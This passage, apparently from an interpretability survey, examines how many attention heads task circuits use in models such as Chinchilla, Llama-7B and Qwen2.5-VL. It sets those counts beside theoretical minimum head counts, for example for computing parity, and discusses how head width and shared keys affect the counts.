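GPT-2 small has 144 heads and the four-layer docstring model has 32, but models with billions of parameters have about 500 to more than 5,000. Researchers can't examine that many by hand, so they usually trace only part of a circuit or test the heads that a quick search ranks highest. Their counts range from five heads to more than a hundred, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they chose to count.

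### The last 32 heads of a circuit in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, made an early attempt at circuit analysis on a model of this size. They studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads. The task came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from biology to accounting. The prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to give the letter of the right one. They studied only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer.

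They scored every head and MLP by its direct effect at the last token. If $f$ is a component's output, $u_y$ the vector that reads off the logit of letter $y$, and $c$ the correct letter, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\left(u_c - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{y \in \{A,B,C,D\}} u_y\right)\cdot f$$

where RMS is the size of the final residual stream, by which the model divides before computing logits. Averaged over 128 questions, 45 components supplied 80% of the summed positive effect: 32 heads and 13 MLPs. The rest came from a long tail of small contributions, so a cut-off of 90% would have given a longer list.

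To check the list, the researchers ran Chinchilla on one question and replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs from a second question that had a different answer. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question. But the replacement outputs came from a full run on the second question, so they already contained the results of all the earlier computation, including recognising the right answer. The 45 components are the end of the circuit, and the test does not show how many heads come before them.

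Lieberum and colleagues traced some of those earlier steps. The 32 include "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the right label and copy it. Six heads strongly affect where the correct letter heads attend. Three of the six attend to the end of the right answer's text and bring information from there to the last token. One of those three, 24.18, is also among the 32 because it has a direct effect. A large, diffuse set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, helps store each label's letter at that label's position. The researchers didn't work out how the model matches the question to the right answer, so the total number of heads in the circuit is unknown.

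The score also misses part of the final stage, because a head that raises all four letters equally scores zero, even though something has to make the model answer with a letter. On the other hand, the list may include components whose effects later layers cancel. The two with the largest direct effects changed the answer much less when the researchers patched them and let the rest of the model respond. On questions where B was right, patching almost any of the 45 components on its own made the right answer less likely, which the researchers couldn't explain.

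### Three dimensions out of 128

A head in Chinchilla has 128 dimensions, but the correct letter heads need very few of them for this task. Lieberum and colleagues collected these heads' queries at the last token and their keys at the four labels, over 1,024 questions. They subtracted the averages and used singular value decomposition to find the directions of greatest variation. Three directions captured 65–80% of the variation in queries and keys, and three captured 80–90% of the variation in values. When they rebuilt the heads' attention from only three dimensions, the model performed as well as with all 128.

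The heads probably need three dimensions because the test has four options. Four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted, and the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. On a test with ten options, the same heads might need up to nine dimensions.

The researchers suspected that the three dimensions represent "the Nth item in a list", and changed the prompts to test this. Using other separators between the answers, or removing the introductory sentence, made little difference. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the improvement it should have produced. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were shorter. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the correct letter heads seemed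 to contribute nothing.

These dimensions therefore partly represent a position in a list and partly represent the specific letters A to D. A short description such as "attends to the right item and copies its label" fits what the heads do on ordinary questions but doesn't predict what they do with unusual labels.

### Tracking objects in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced a circuit further back. Their prompts place objects in seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads, completes 66% of them correctly, compared with 14% for guessing.

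Each node in their circuit is a head at one token position. They used path patching, starting from the output, and found four groups of nodes:

| Group | Where it acts | Nodes found | Nodes after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | The box's label where it first appears | 5 | 5 |
| Position detectors | The label in the final phrase | 25 | 20 |
| Position transmitters | The last token | 10 | 7 |
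| Value fetchers | The last token | 50 | 40 |

The structure readers gather information about the part of the sentence that describes Box F. The next two groups find the position of the box's object in the list and send it to the last token. The value fetchers use that position to attend to "apple" and copy the word.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, so the researchers chose the initial total of 90 themselves. They then pruned the list with a version of Wang and colleagues' minimality test, again with a threshold of 1%. They kept only nodes that help, so the count excludes any negative heads.

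The 72 remaining nodes match the full model's accuracy of 66% when the researchers mean-ablate every other head. Random circuits with the same number of nodes at each position score zero. The researchers left all the MLPs running because they were studying how information moves between tokens. The circuit is incomplete. When the value fetchers are removed, the full model still gets 19% right while the circuit gets nothing right, so heads outside the circuit can partly replace them, perhaps through self-repair.

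Prakash and colleagues count these as 72 heads, but some heads appear in more than one group. Head 11.23 appears in three groups, at three positions, and three other heads appear in two groups each. The 72 nodes therefore contain 67 different heads.

### The same heads after fine-tuning

The researchers tested the same 72 nodes in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B: Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, trained on arithmetic. The arithmetic models are much better at tracking objects, with 82% accuracy. The 72 nodes reached 65% in Vicuna, 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat.

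The same heads thus perform better in Goat than in Llama, a difference that a head count can't measure. Their outputs must have improved. When the researchers copied the outputs of Goat's value fetchers into Llama, Llama's accuracy rose to Goat's level.

Prakash and colleagues also searched Goat and FLoat from scratch and found 175 nodes in each. Goat's nodes comprise 151 different heads, more than twice Llama's 67. They conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit, but their results allow another explanation. They began with 200 nodes in Goat and 90 in Llama, and pruning removed 25 from Goat and 18 from Llama, so most of the difference existed before pruning. When they kept only Goat's 175 nodes in the original Llama, its accuracy rose to 77%, above the 66% of both Llama's own circuit and the full model.

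At least some of the additional heads are evidently useful in Llama too, since the larger circuit does better there than the smaller one. Starting both searches with 200 nodes would show how much of the gap between 72 and 175 comes from fine-tuning.

### Five heads for mathematics

In more recent studies of large models, researchers often look for the heads a model needs for a task without tracing the circuit. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for such heads in three Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), short programming tasks (MBPP), rhyming and swearing.

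Removing each of 1,024 heads in turn takes 1,024 runs of the whole test. Bair and colleagues instead zeroed a different random set of heads in each run, and needed only 100 to 400 runs. If $y$ lists the scores, $\Phi$ records which heads were off in each of the $M$ runs, and $\beta_0$ is the score with every head on, they estimated the heads' effects $x$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

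The first term makes the estimated effects fit the scores. The second pushes most of these effects to zero, on the assumption that few heads matter. The researchers then removed the five heads estimated to be most harmful and measured accuracy on the full test.

Removing the selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to 37.8%, while its average on four general tests fell by one percentage point. Mean ablation lowered GSM8K accuracy by 36 points instead of 41, and removing five random heads lowered it by about six. The model clearly depends on the selected heads, but Bair and colleagues call them necessary and not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, models that kept only these heads performed poorly.

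The researchers chose the number of heads, five, in advance. They say that fewer than five heads usually matter and that removing two of them, 16.21 and 15.13, accounts for 35 points of the loss. Nikankin and colleagues had already found that these two attend to the first and second number in a sum. The method's choice of the other three heads is less stable. With 100 runs, it found on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when the researchers removed heads one at a time, and with 300 runs it found about half.

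The equation adds up the effects of single heads, so it can miss redundant ones. For GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, each run switched off about 2% of the heads. At that rate, a given pair of heads would be off together in about 0.04% of runs, so almost never in 100 runs.

Bair and colleagues also exclude heads that many tasks need. Removing head 1.29 alone cuts Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score to about 1%, but it also ruins performance on programming and most of the general tests, so the head doesn't count as a mathematics head. The count of five includes only specialised heads, and the model needs others to solve the same problems.

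### Forty-three heads for counting dots

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a threshold to determine the head count. They studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text, counts up to ten objects in a picture. It counts black dots on a white background correctly 76% of the time. Its language part has 28 layers of 28 heads, or 784 in total.

The researchers made 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the other image and measured the change in the logit difference between the two answers. For 43 heads, or 5.5%, the change was above 0.05 in the expected direction. Some of these heads attend to the image and carry information about the number of dots towards the answer. Others, in later layers, gather the outputs of earlier heads.

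This test measures each head alone, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose if all 43 were removed together. Che and colleagues consider complete circuits intractable in such models because of the models' size and backup heads. The count also leaves out the MLPs, heads that work against the right answer, and the separate network that first processes the image.

A slightly different threshold would change the total a lot. In the published ranking of the 20 most important heads, the first three score from 0.72 to 0.80, the tenth scores 0.16 and the twentieth scores 0.054. A threshold of 0.1 would leave 13 heads, and a threshold of 0.5 would leave four. The ranking is hard to reconcile with the total of 43, since the other 23 heads would all have to score between 0.050 and 0.054. According to the table's caption, the scores come from ablation, so they may not be the scores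 the researchers compared with the threshold.

### Comparing the counts

The next table puts these counts beside those from smaller models.

| Study and model | Heads found | All heads | Share | What the number includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Janiak, four-layer model, docstrings | 8 | 32 | 25% | Heads with an explained role | Three heads that raise accuracy further |
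| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 26 | 144 | 18% | Heads at every stage, with backups and negative heads | MLPs |
| Hanna and colleagues, GPT-2 small, greater-than | 7 | 144 | 4.9% | Heads that carry the start year | Four MLPs, listed separately |
| Lieberum and colleagues, Chinchilla 70B, multiple choice | 32 | 5,120 | 0.6% | Heads with a large direct effect on the answer | Most earlier heads, negative heads, 13 MLPs listed separately |
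| Prakash and colleagues, Llama-7B, objects in boxes | 67 | 1,024 | 6.5% | Helpful heads in four groups | MLPs, negative heads |
| Prakash and colleagues, Goat-7B, objects in boxes | 151 | 1,024 | 15% | The same, from a longer starting list | MLPs, negative heads |
| Bair and colleagues, six models, four abilities | 5 | 512–1,920 | 0.3–1% | A fixed number of specialised heads | Heads that many tasks need, MLPs |
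| Che and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counting dots | 43 | 784 | 5.5% | Heads that pass a threshold one at a time | MLPs, the image network, negative heads |

Circuits seem to take up a smaller share of larger models in the table's third column, partly because the count for Chinchilla, the largest model, covers only the end of the circuit. It would be fairer to compare Chinchilla's 32 heads with the 40 value fetchers in Llama-7B, which also act directly on the output. Even those counts are not fully comparable, because the tasks differ and one list stops at 80% of the summed direct effect while the other stops at a 1% change in accuracy.

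Comparing shares also assumes that a larger model should use more heads for the same task. If copying a name takes three heads in a model with 144, the same share in a model with 5,120 would be 107, but the larger model does not have to use that many.

### One task in models of different sizes

Bair and colleagues applied one method to the same tasks in models of different sizes. They fixed the count at five, so their results can't show whether it grows. They do show how much each model depends on its five most important specialised heads. The percentages in this table are the share of the normal score that each model lost:

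| Model | GSM8K score, normal → ablated | Share lost, GSM8K | Share lost, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% → 10.1% | 69% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% → 24.8% | 62% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% → 37.8% | 52% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5% → 31.9% | 50% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% → 22.1% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8% → 22.5% | 51% | 100% |

Bair and colleagues conclude that abilities are more localised in larger models, because removing five heads lowers those models' scores by more percentage points. This comparison is misleading for the smallest Llama model, which can lose at most 33 points on GSM8K. As a share of the normal score, the GSM8K loss falls with size in the Llama models and shows no consistent trend with size in the Qwen models. The Llama trend is also uncertain, because results varied by about seven points between repeated searches.

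On programming tasks, the share of the score that five heads account for depends much more on model family than on size. It is about a fifth in every Llama model and more than 90% in every Qwen model. Differences in training data or architecture could explain this. A researcher who compared a small Llama model with a large Qwen model could easily mistake the difference between families for an effect of size.

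The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model scores 26% on MMLU when it has to answer with a letter, which is close to guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model scores 68%. Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller and newer model, scores 46%. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller Chinchilla models fail because multiple-choice questions were rare in their training data.

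Bair and colleagues also found that Llama-3.2-1B depends on a single head for such questions. Removing head 0.22 reduces its MMLU score to chance but hardly affects most other tasks. Removing either of two heads has this effect in Llama-3.2-3B, and the researchers found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest model seems to depend less on any one specialised head for this ability, which is the opposite of their general conclusion.

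### Do harder tasks use more heads?

Bair and colleagues report Llama-3.1-8B's score on each task after removing each number of heads from one to five. From these scores we can work out how many heads must be removed to halve performance: one for swearing, four each for mathematics and rhyming, and more than five for programming.

This is a better basis for comparison than most, because the model, the type of ablation and the search method are the same for every task. It only weakly supports the idea that harder tasks use more heads. Solving a mathematics problem in several steps is presumably harder than finding a rhyme, yet both take four heads. Programming comes last in this model, but in the Qwen models ablating five heads removed almost the whole programming score.

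The numbers are also upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller set. On GSM8K, removing five heads chosen by a slow search, which at each step picked the head whose removal did the most harm, lowered the model's score by 55 points. The fast search lowered it by 48 in the same comparison. Removing a few heads can also break a task that needs many. For example, a single head that brings the problem's first number to the last token may be indispensable, even if the model needs many others afterwards.

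Repeating this calculation for all six models would answer the question about size more directly. Each calculation would have to use the same ablation method, the same rule for excluding heads that many tasks need, and the same target, such as half the normal score.

### The number and width of heads

Even a perfect comparison of head counts across models would depend on how designers divide each model into heads. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 heads in each layer, Llama-3.2-3B has 24, and Qwen-2.5-3B has 16. The smallest model has the most heads per layer because its heads have 64 dimensions, while heads in the other two have 128.

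The correct letter heads in Chinchilla show why a head count depends on head width. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, three of their 128 dimensions are enough to determine where they attend. A designer could therefore replace such a head with two 64-dimensional heads that share its attention pattern and each carry half of its values. For this task, the pair would write the same output to the residual stream, but the circuit would have one more head.

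### Heads that share keys and values

In GPT-2 and the first Llama models, every head has its own queries, keys and values. All six models that Bair and colleagues studied use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but each head keeps its own queries and output matrix. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Sharing saves memory when the model generates text, because the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

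For a head $h$ in group $g$, the output becomes

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^{(h)}_{ij}\, W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(g)} x_j$$

Heads in the same group can still have different attention patterns $A^{(h)}$ because their queries differ, but they all read the same value vector, $W_V^{(g)} x_j$, from any token $j$ they attend to.

This changes what it means to count two heads with the same attention pattern. In GPT-2, such a pair can carry more information than one head. Within a group, their outputs add up to

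$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\left(W_O^{(1)} + W_O^{(2)}\right) W_V^{(g)} x_j$$

which is exactly the output of one head with the summed output matrix. Counting two heads here counts one operation twice. If the heads of a group attend to different tokens, they do make separate transfers, although they still look for the same kind of information at each token.

When several heads share keys and values, zeroing one head's output leaves those keys and values intact for the rest of the group, but replacing a shared key or value affects every head in the group. Researchers who treat queries, keys and values as separate nodes in a circuit search therefore have to decide whether to count a value shared by four heads as one node or four.

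Important heads seem to cluster in groups that share keys and values. Bair and colleagues noticed that their lists sometimes include several heads from one group. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, three of the five heads for arithmetic (11.13, 11.14 and 11.15) are in the same group. The researchers suggest that such an ability may rely on information that several heads read in parallel.

Che and colleagues' ranking of heads for counting dots shows the same pattern more strongly. The language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has four sets of keys and values in each layer, and each set serves seven consecutive heads. The three most important heads, 26.24, 26.25 and 26.26, all share one set. The top 20 heads use only 11 sets. If we picked 20 heads at random, keeping the number in each layer the same, we'd expect them to use about 16.

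## How many heads a task needs in theory and in minimal models

The number of heads counted in a trained model depends on the ablation, the threshold and how the designers divided the model into heads. We can avoid ablations and thresholds by asking for the smallest number of heads with which any model of a given type could do a task. Rajaraman and colleagues call this minimum the head complexity of a function, and their results are the strongest case for treating the head as a unit of complexity.

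One minimal model has a single attention layer and no MLP. It reads a string of bits followed by a query token, "?", where it gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs exactly $k$ heads to compute the parity of $k$ bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even). If $k$ heads can compute a yes-or-no function, embeddings of $2k+1$ numbers are enough. Each extra head therefore lets the model compute something that fewer heads can't, however wide the heads or precise the arithmetic.

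### Why one head can't compute the parity of two bits

The number of ones is even for the inputs 00 and 11 and odd for 01 and 10. At the query token, the head gives each token a positive weight $r$. Each token also has a value $u$, which measures how far it pushes the answer towards "even". The head's output is the weighted average

$$\Delta(x_1,x_2)=\frac{r_?u_?+r_1(x_1)\,u_1(x_1)+r_2(x_2)\,u_2(x_2)}{r_?+r_1(x_1)+r_2(x_2)}$$

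The model answers "odd" if this is negative and "even" otherwise. The denominator is always positive, so only the sign of the numerator matters. Each term in the numerator reads at most one bit, so we can write it as

$$s(x_1,x_2)=a+f(x_1)+g(x_2)$$

Now add $s$ for the two even inputs and subtract it for the two odd ones:

$$s(0,0)-s(0,1)-s(1,0)+s(1,1)=0$$

The sum $s(0,0) - s(0,1) - s(1,0) + s(1,1)$ is zero because every term appears as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign. For example, $f(0)$ appears with a plus in $s(0,0)$ and a minus in $s(0,1)$. But to compute parity, $s(0,0)$ and $s(1,1)$ must be at least zero and the other two must be negative, which would make the sum positive. One head therefore can't compute parity. The proof doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, so a wider head can't compute it either.

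Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, describe a geometric version of this argument by Viswanathan. The head's output vectors for 01 and 10 lie on the line segment between its outputs for 00 and 11. No linear threshold can put both ends of a segment on one side and a point between them on the other.

With $k$ heads, the output is a sum of $k$ fractions. Multiplying by all the denominators gives a sum of products with $k$ factors each, and each factor depends on at most one bit. If the input has $k+1$ bits, every product omits at least one bit and therefore cancels in the alternating sum. Rajaraman and colleagues use the same argument for a chain of induction steps, in which each step starts from the token that the previous one found. One attention layer needs at least $k+1$ heads to follow $k+1$ such steps.

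*Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention* (2026) uses a similar alternating sum to prove a limit on kernel attention, a family of alternatives to softmax attention. The limit holds for any fixed number of heads.

### Two heads are enough

Two heads can compute the parity of two bits by responding to $c$, the number of ones. Following Rajaraman and colleagues' construction, let head A give each 0 a weight of 0.5 and each 1 a weight of 1.5, so that its weights add up to $c+1$. Head B gives each 0 a weight of 1 and each 1 a weight of 2, for a total of $c+2$. Both ignore the query token. If head A's values are 49 for a 0 and 25 for a 1, and head B's are −48 and −24, the two heads together output

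$$\frac{49+13c}{c+1}-\frac{96}{c+2}$$

| Number of ones | Head A | Head B | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | −48 | 1 | Even |
| 1 | 31 | −32 | −1 | Odd |
| 2 | 25 | −24 | 1 | Even |

As the number of ones rises, head A's output only falls and head B's only rises. Their sum can change direction because the two outputs change at different rates. Without head B, the model would always answer "even", and without head A it would always answer "odd". Both heads would therefore be counted under any reasonable ablation, but neither does anything a researcher would recognise as half of parity.

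Viswanathan's solution also uses two heads, but they are easier to interpret. One head detects whether both bits are 1, and the other detects whether at least one bit is 1. The number of ones is odd when at least one bit is 1 but not both. So even if we know that the minimum is exactly two heads, we can't infer which algorithm they carry out.

### Most functions need a huge number of heads

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that $2^n$ heads are enough for any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits. Every such function is a sum of products of bits. For example, the parity of two bits is

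$$x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$$

which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The construction uses one head for each product. The head attends to the query token only when all the bits in its product are 1, because any 0 among them would draw nearly all the attention. This is a wasteful way to compute parity. It takes three heads for two bits and $2^n-1$ for $n$ bits, although $n$ would do.

The answers of a model with $k$ attention heads depend on roughly $4kn$ numbers when the input has $n$ bits, however wide the heads are. A theorem about polynomials therefore limits the model to at most $2^{O(kn^2)}$ different functions, where $O$ hides a constant factor. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions of $n$ bits, so almost all of them need on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads or more. For 20 bits, $2^n/n^2$ is about 2,600.

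The functions in "almost all functions" are mostly arbitrary tables of answers with no pattern to exploit. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a natural function that needs exponentially many heads. The tasks in circuit studies follow rules that can be stated in a sentence or two, so we can learn little about them from this bound.

### MLPs and extra layers change the minimum

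Parity needs as many heads as bits only if the model has no MLP. Suppose one head attends equally to two bits and outputs their average $z$, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. An MLP with two neurons can then compute

$$\max(0,\,2z-1)+\max(0,\,1-2z)-\tfrac12$$

This is 0.5 when the bits are equal and −0.5 when they differ. One head and two neurons have replaced two heads.

Hsu and Xu work out the exchange exactly for a model that applies a polynomial to the heads' output. With $H$ heads and a polynomial of degree $D$, the model can compute the parity of $n$ bits if and only if

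$$D\times H\ge n$$

Computing the parity of twelve bits takes 12 heads with a linear read-out, three heads with a polynomial of degree 4, or one head with a polynomial of degree 12. A low head count can therefore mean that a later part of the model does more of the computation, as in the greater-than circuit, where the heads seem only to copy the start year. But an MLP can make up for only so many missing heads. According to an earlier result that Hsu and Xu cite, an attention layer followed by an MLP of fixed size can't compute parity for inputs of every length.

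The minimum also depends on where the model gives its answer. Tesfaye and colleagues (2026), in *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One*, studied a task whose input is two items, a selector that is 1 or 2, and a fixed query token. The model must name the selected item at the query token. One head can't do this at any width, but two narrow heads can. If the model answers at the selector instead, the impossibility proof no longer applies, because the head's query can depend on which item to choose. A two-layer model could also use one head to bring the selector to the last token and another to pick the item.

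GPT-2 small has 12 layers with an MLP in each, so none of these lower limits applies to its circuits. The limits show that the number of heads can measure complexity exactly in one kind of model, but they don't show that a circuit with 26 heads does more than a circuit with seven in another kind.

### Splitting one head into two

A trained model may also use far more heads than the minimum. We can see how far apart the two numbers can be by splitting a head without changing what it computes. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions. Put the first 32 rows of its value matrix, with the matching columns of its output matrix, into one new head, and put the rest into another. Both new heads keep the original queries and keys, so they have the same attention pattern, and

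$$W_O W_V = W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(1)}+W_O^{(2)}W_V^{(2)}$$

An attention head can be split into two heads that together write exactly what the original wrote. If we split all 144 heads in the model this way, it would have 288 heads and make the same predictions on every text. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) would grow from 26 heads to 52. We could keep splitting until each head writes in only one direction, which would turn the 26 heads into 1,664.

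Each split adds 98,304 weights to the new model by copying a query and a key matrix. The copies compute nothing new, so the extra weights don't make the computation more complex.

A search wouldn't necessarily find twice as many heads after the split. Suppose removing the original head changes the score by 1.2% and removing either half changes it by 0.6%. With a threshold of 1%, the search would include the original head but neither half. Splitting doesn't change head complexity, because models with unnecessary heads don't affect a minimum over all models.

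### Training doesn't always find the smallest solution

Models that differ only in their initial weights can learn to use different numbers of heads for the same task. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained models with two layers and one head per layer to sort lists, usually of 16 numbers, although one layer is enough for this task. All the trained models sorted such lists perfectly. When the researchers removed the attention in the second layer, some models still sorted them perfectly, while others got almost every list wrong. A researcher would therefore count one head in some models and two in others.

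The second head is useful in the models that use it. Unlike the one-head solutions, those models also sort much longer lists almost perfectly. The one-head solutions fail even on short lists of consecutive integers, which are rare in the training data. But when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the models that relied on one head did better on longer lists than those that used more.

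In sorting, the one-head solution may rely more on the MLPs. Its head spreads noticeable attention over about 3.6 numbers at a time, compared with about 1.5 for each head in the two-head solutions. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the MLPs then choose the right number from among them.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reported that most layers of models trained with 12 or 16 heads per layer needed only their best head at test time. In a translation model, though, leaving only one head in the last layer that attends to the source sentence lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by at least 13.5 points. The experiment reduced only one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that one head per layer would be enough for the whole model.

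A solution built by hand proves that a certain number of heads is enough for a task, but trained models can use fewer. In *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), the model must identify which of five distances back in the text determines the next token. The hand-built solution has three layers, with several heads in the second. Models trained with only one, two or three heads in that layer still followed the same steps. They seemed to combine information that the hand-built solution keeps in separate heads, in a way the researchers couldn't interpret.

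### Two heads for a symbolic version of the IOI task

We can also look for a small number of heads by training tiny models on one task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, did this for IOI. Each input has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a marker where the model must give the name that occurs only once. Six names allow only 60 such inputs, and every training batch contained all of them.

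The models have no MLPs, and their residual stream has eight dimensions. The heads in a layer share these dimensions, so a layer with two heads has as many parameters as a layer with one. A model with one layer and one head narrowed the answer to the two names in the input but gave each a probability of about 50%. With two heads, the model was right every time.

One of the two heads attends to the first two names and adds both to the output. The other compares the repeated name with the name that occurs once and mostly writes the difference between the right name and the wrong one. Adding the two outputs cancels the wrong name:

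$$(\text{right}+\text{wrong})+(\text{right}-\text{wrong})=2\times\text{right}$$

The division of labour is less clean in the trained model, because the second head also writes some of the sum. This division also depends on position embeddings. A model trained without them reached only about 70% accuracy, and its two heads had similar attention patterns.

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, which performed about as well. To find out how the second head used the first, he removed the first head's output from the second head's queries, values or keys. Accuracy fell by about 100% when he removed it from the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Adhikari says that the information passes mainly through queries and keys, but the ablation suggests that it passes mainly through queries and values.

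### Why two heads and 26 heads aren't comparable

The symbolic task is much easier than GPT-2 small's, so the difference between these two heads and GPT-2 small's 26 doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model uses 13 times as many heads as it needs. Adhikari may still be right that circuits in large models are overly complex because the models have to handle many tasks at once.

In Adhikari's inputs, the repeated name always comes just before the final marker, so the model doesn't have to detect which name occurs twice. It can raise the scores of the first two names and lower the score of whichever name is in third place. GPT-2 small has to find the repetition in sentences of varying length and wording, and nine of the 26 heads in its circuit help with this. Another ten are backups or negative name movers. The remaining seven choose the name and copy it, and seven is a fairer number than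 26 to compare with the two heads in Adhikari's model.

The two models also differ in how much they have to generalise. Adhikari tested his model on the same 60 inputs he trained it on, and acknowledges that he didn't examine longer or more varied sequences. The heads in the two-head model are also much smaller, with 128 parameters each, compared with 196,608 for a head in GPT-2 small.

Even the symbolic task doesn't require two heads in every kind of one-layer model. Adhikari's models add a vector for the name to a vector for its position, so a head can't easily copy "John" from one place and suppress "John" from another. Rajaraman and colleagues also allow a separate vector for every combination of token and position, which would make one head enough. The head could attend equally to the three names, with a value of +1 for a name in either of the first two places and −2 for a name in the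 third. Apart from a constant factor, the right name would score 1, the repeated name −1 and all others 0. In GPT-2 small, earlier layers could build vectors that combine a name with its position, so a later head might depend less on other heads than Adhikari's result suggests.

Researchers could test whether GPT-2 small uses more heads than it needs by training models of different sizes on the sentences from Wang and colleagues' study and finding the smallest one that handles unseen names and templates. They could then add ordinary text to the training data and check whether the number of heads rises.

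### Many narrow heads or a few wide ones

Adhikari gave each of the two heads half the width of the single head. Designers of large models also usually make heads narrower when they add more of them. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, found that in nearly every transformer the number of heads equals the width of the residual stream divided by the width of a head. Whether having more but narrower heads helps depends on the task.

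Narrow heads can limit a model. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) reported that a head with fewer dimensions than the input has tokens can't produce every attention pattern. BERT-large, an early language model from Google, has a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions and was trained mostly on inputs of 128 tokens. Its performance got worse when it had more than eight heads, and so fewer than 128 dimensions per head.

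Amsel and colleagues give a more extreme example in a paper later retitled *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers: When Adding More Heads Hurts* (2025). The model receives several vectors and must return the one closest to a query vector. One head as wide as the vectors can do this to any desired accuracy because it compares them in every direction. A head of rank $r$ compares them in only $r$ directions. If the vectors have $d$ dimensions and the task requires high accuracy, the number of narrow heads needed grows exponentially with $d-r$, even when there are only two vectors to choose from. For short inputs, adding a second, nonlinear layer means that far fewer narrow heads are needed. In their experiments, models with two half-width heads did much worse than models with one full-width head.

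This task is unusually demanding because every direction matters equally. By contrast, the heads that Lieberum and colleagues studied in Chinchilla needed only three of their 128 dimensions, so narrower heads would have worked.

For other tasks, one head can need far more width or precision than two. Hsu and Xu consider a layer whose output must let one linear classifier find the smallest number in a list and another find the largest. Two heads can do this with a width that grows only with the logarithm of the largest possible number, $M$. For a single head and a long enough list, the width multiplied by the bits in each value must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt M$. Unlike in the parity task, then, enough extra width or precision can replace the second head. For 2,001 numbers between one and a million, the product must be at least 1,000. This doesn't rule out a head with 128 dimensions and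 eight bits per value, so the difference may matter only for very large problems.

Many narrow heads can also work better when a model has to store many unrelated facts. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) gave each of $m$ items one fixed partner, and the attention layer had to find the partner whenever both were in the input. The items' vectors had fewer dimensions than there were items, so they overlapped. A head that serves every item picks up interference from all of them, but several heads can divide the items among themselves. Adler measured cost by the total key dimension, the number of heads multiplied by the width of each head's keys. For vectors of $d$ dimensions, his designs need a total on the order of

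$$\frac{m^2}{d^2}\log m \;\text{ with one head,}\qquad \frac{m}{d}\log m \;\text{ with } \frac{m}{d} \text{ heads}$$

Adler points out that a different single-head design might do better than this one.

In experiments with 64 to 512 items and vectors of 16 to 64 dimensions, the best number of heads rose with the ratio of items to dimensions. The fitted line gives about seven heads at eight items per dimension and about 46 heads at 32. At the smallest total that worked, the heads were between 5 and 24 dimensions wide.

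The heads follow the same rule in every case, attending to the partner, but they need more capacity as the list of partners gets longer. The total key dimension followed the predicted formula closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. The fit for the number of heads was looser, at 0.82. The number of weights in the query matrices is the total key dimension times $d$, so it grows roughly in proportion to $m\log m$, as does the number of bits needed to write down all the partners. For this task, the total key dimension is a better measure of how much the layer has to store than the number of heads.

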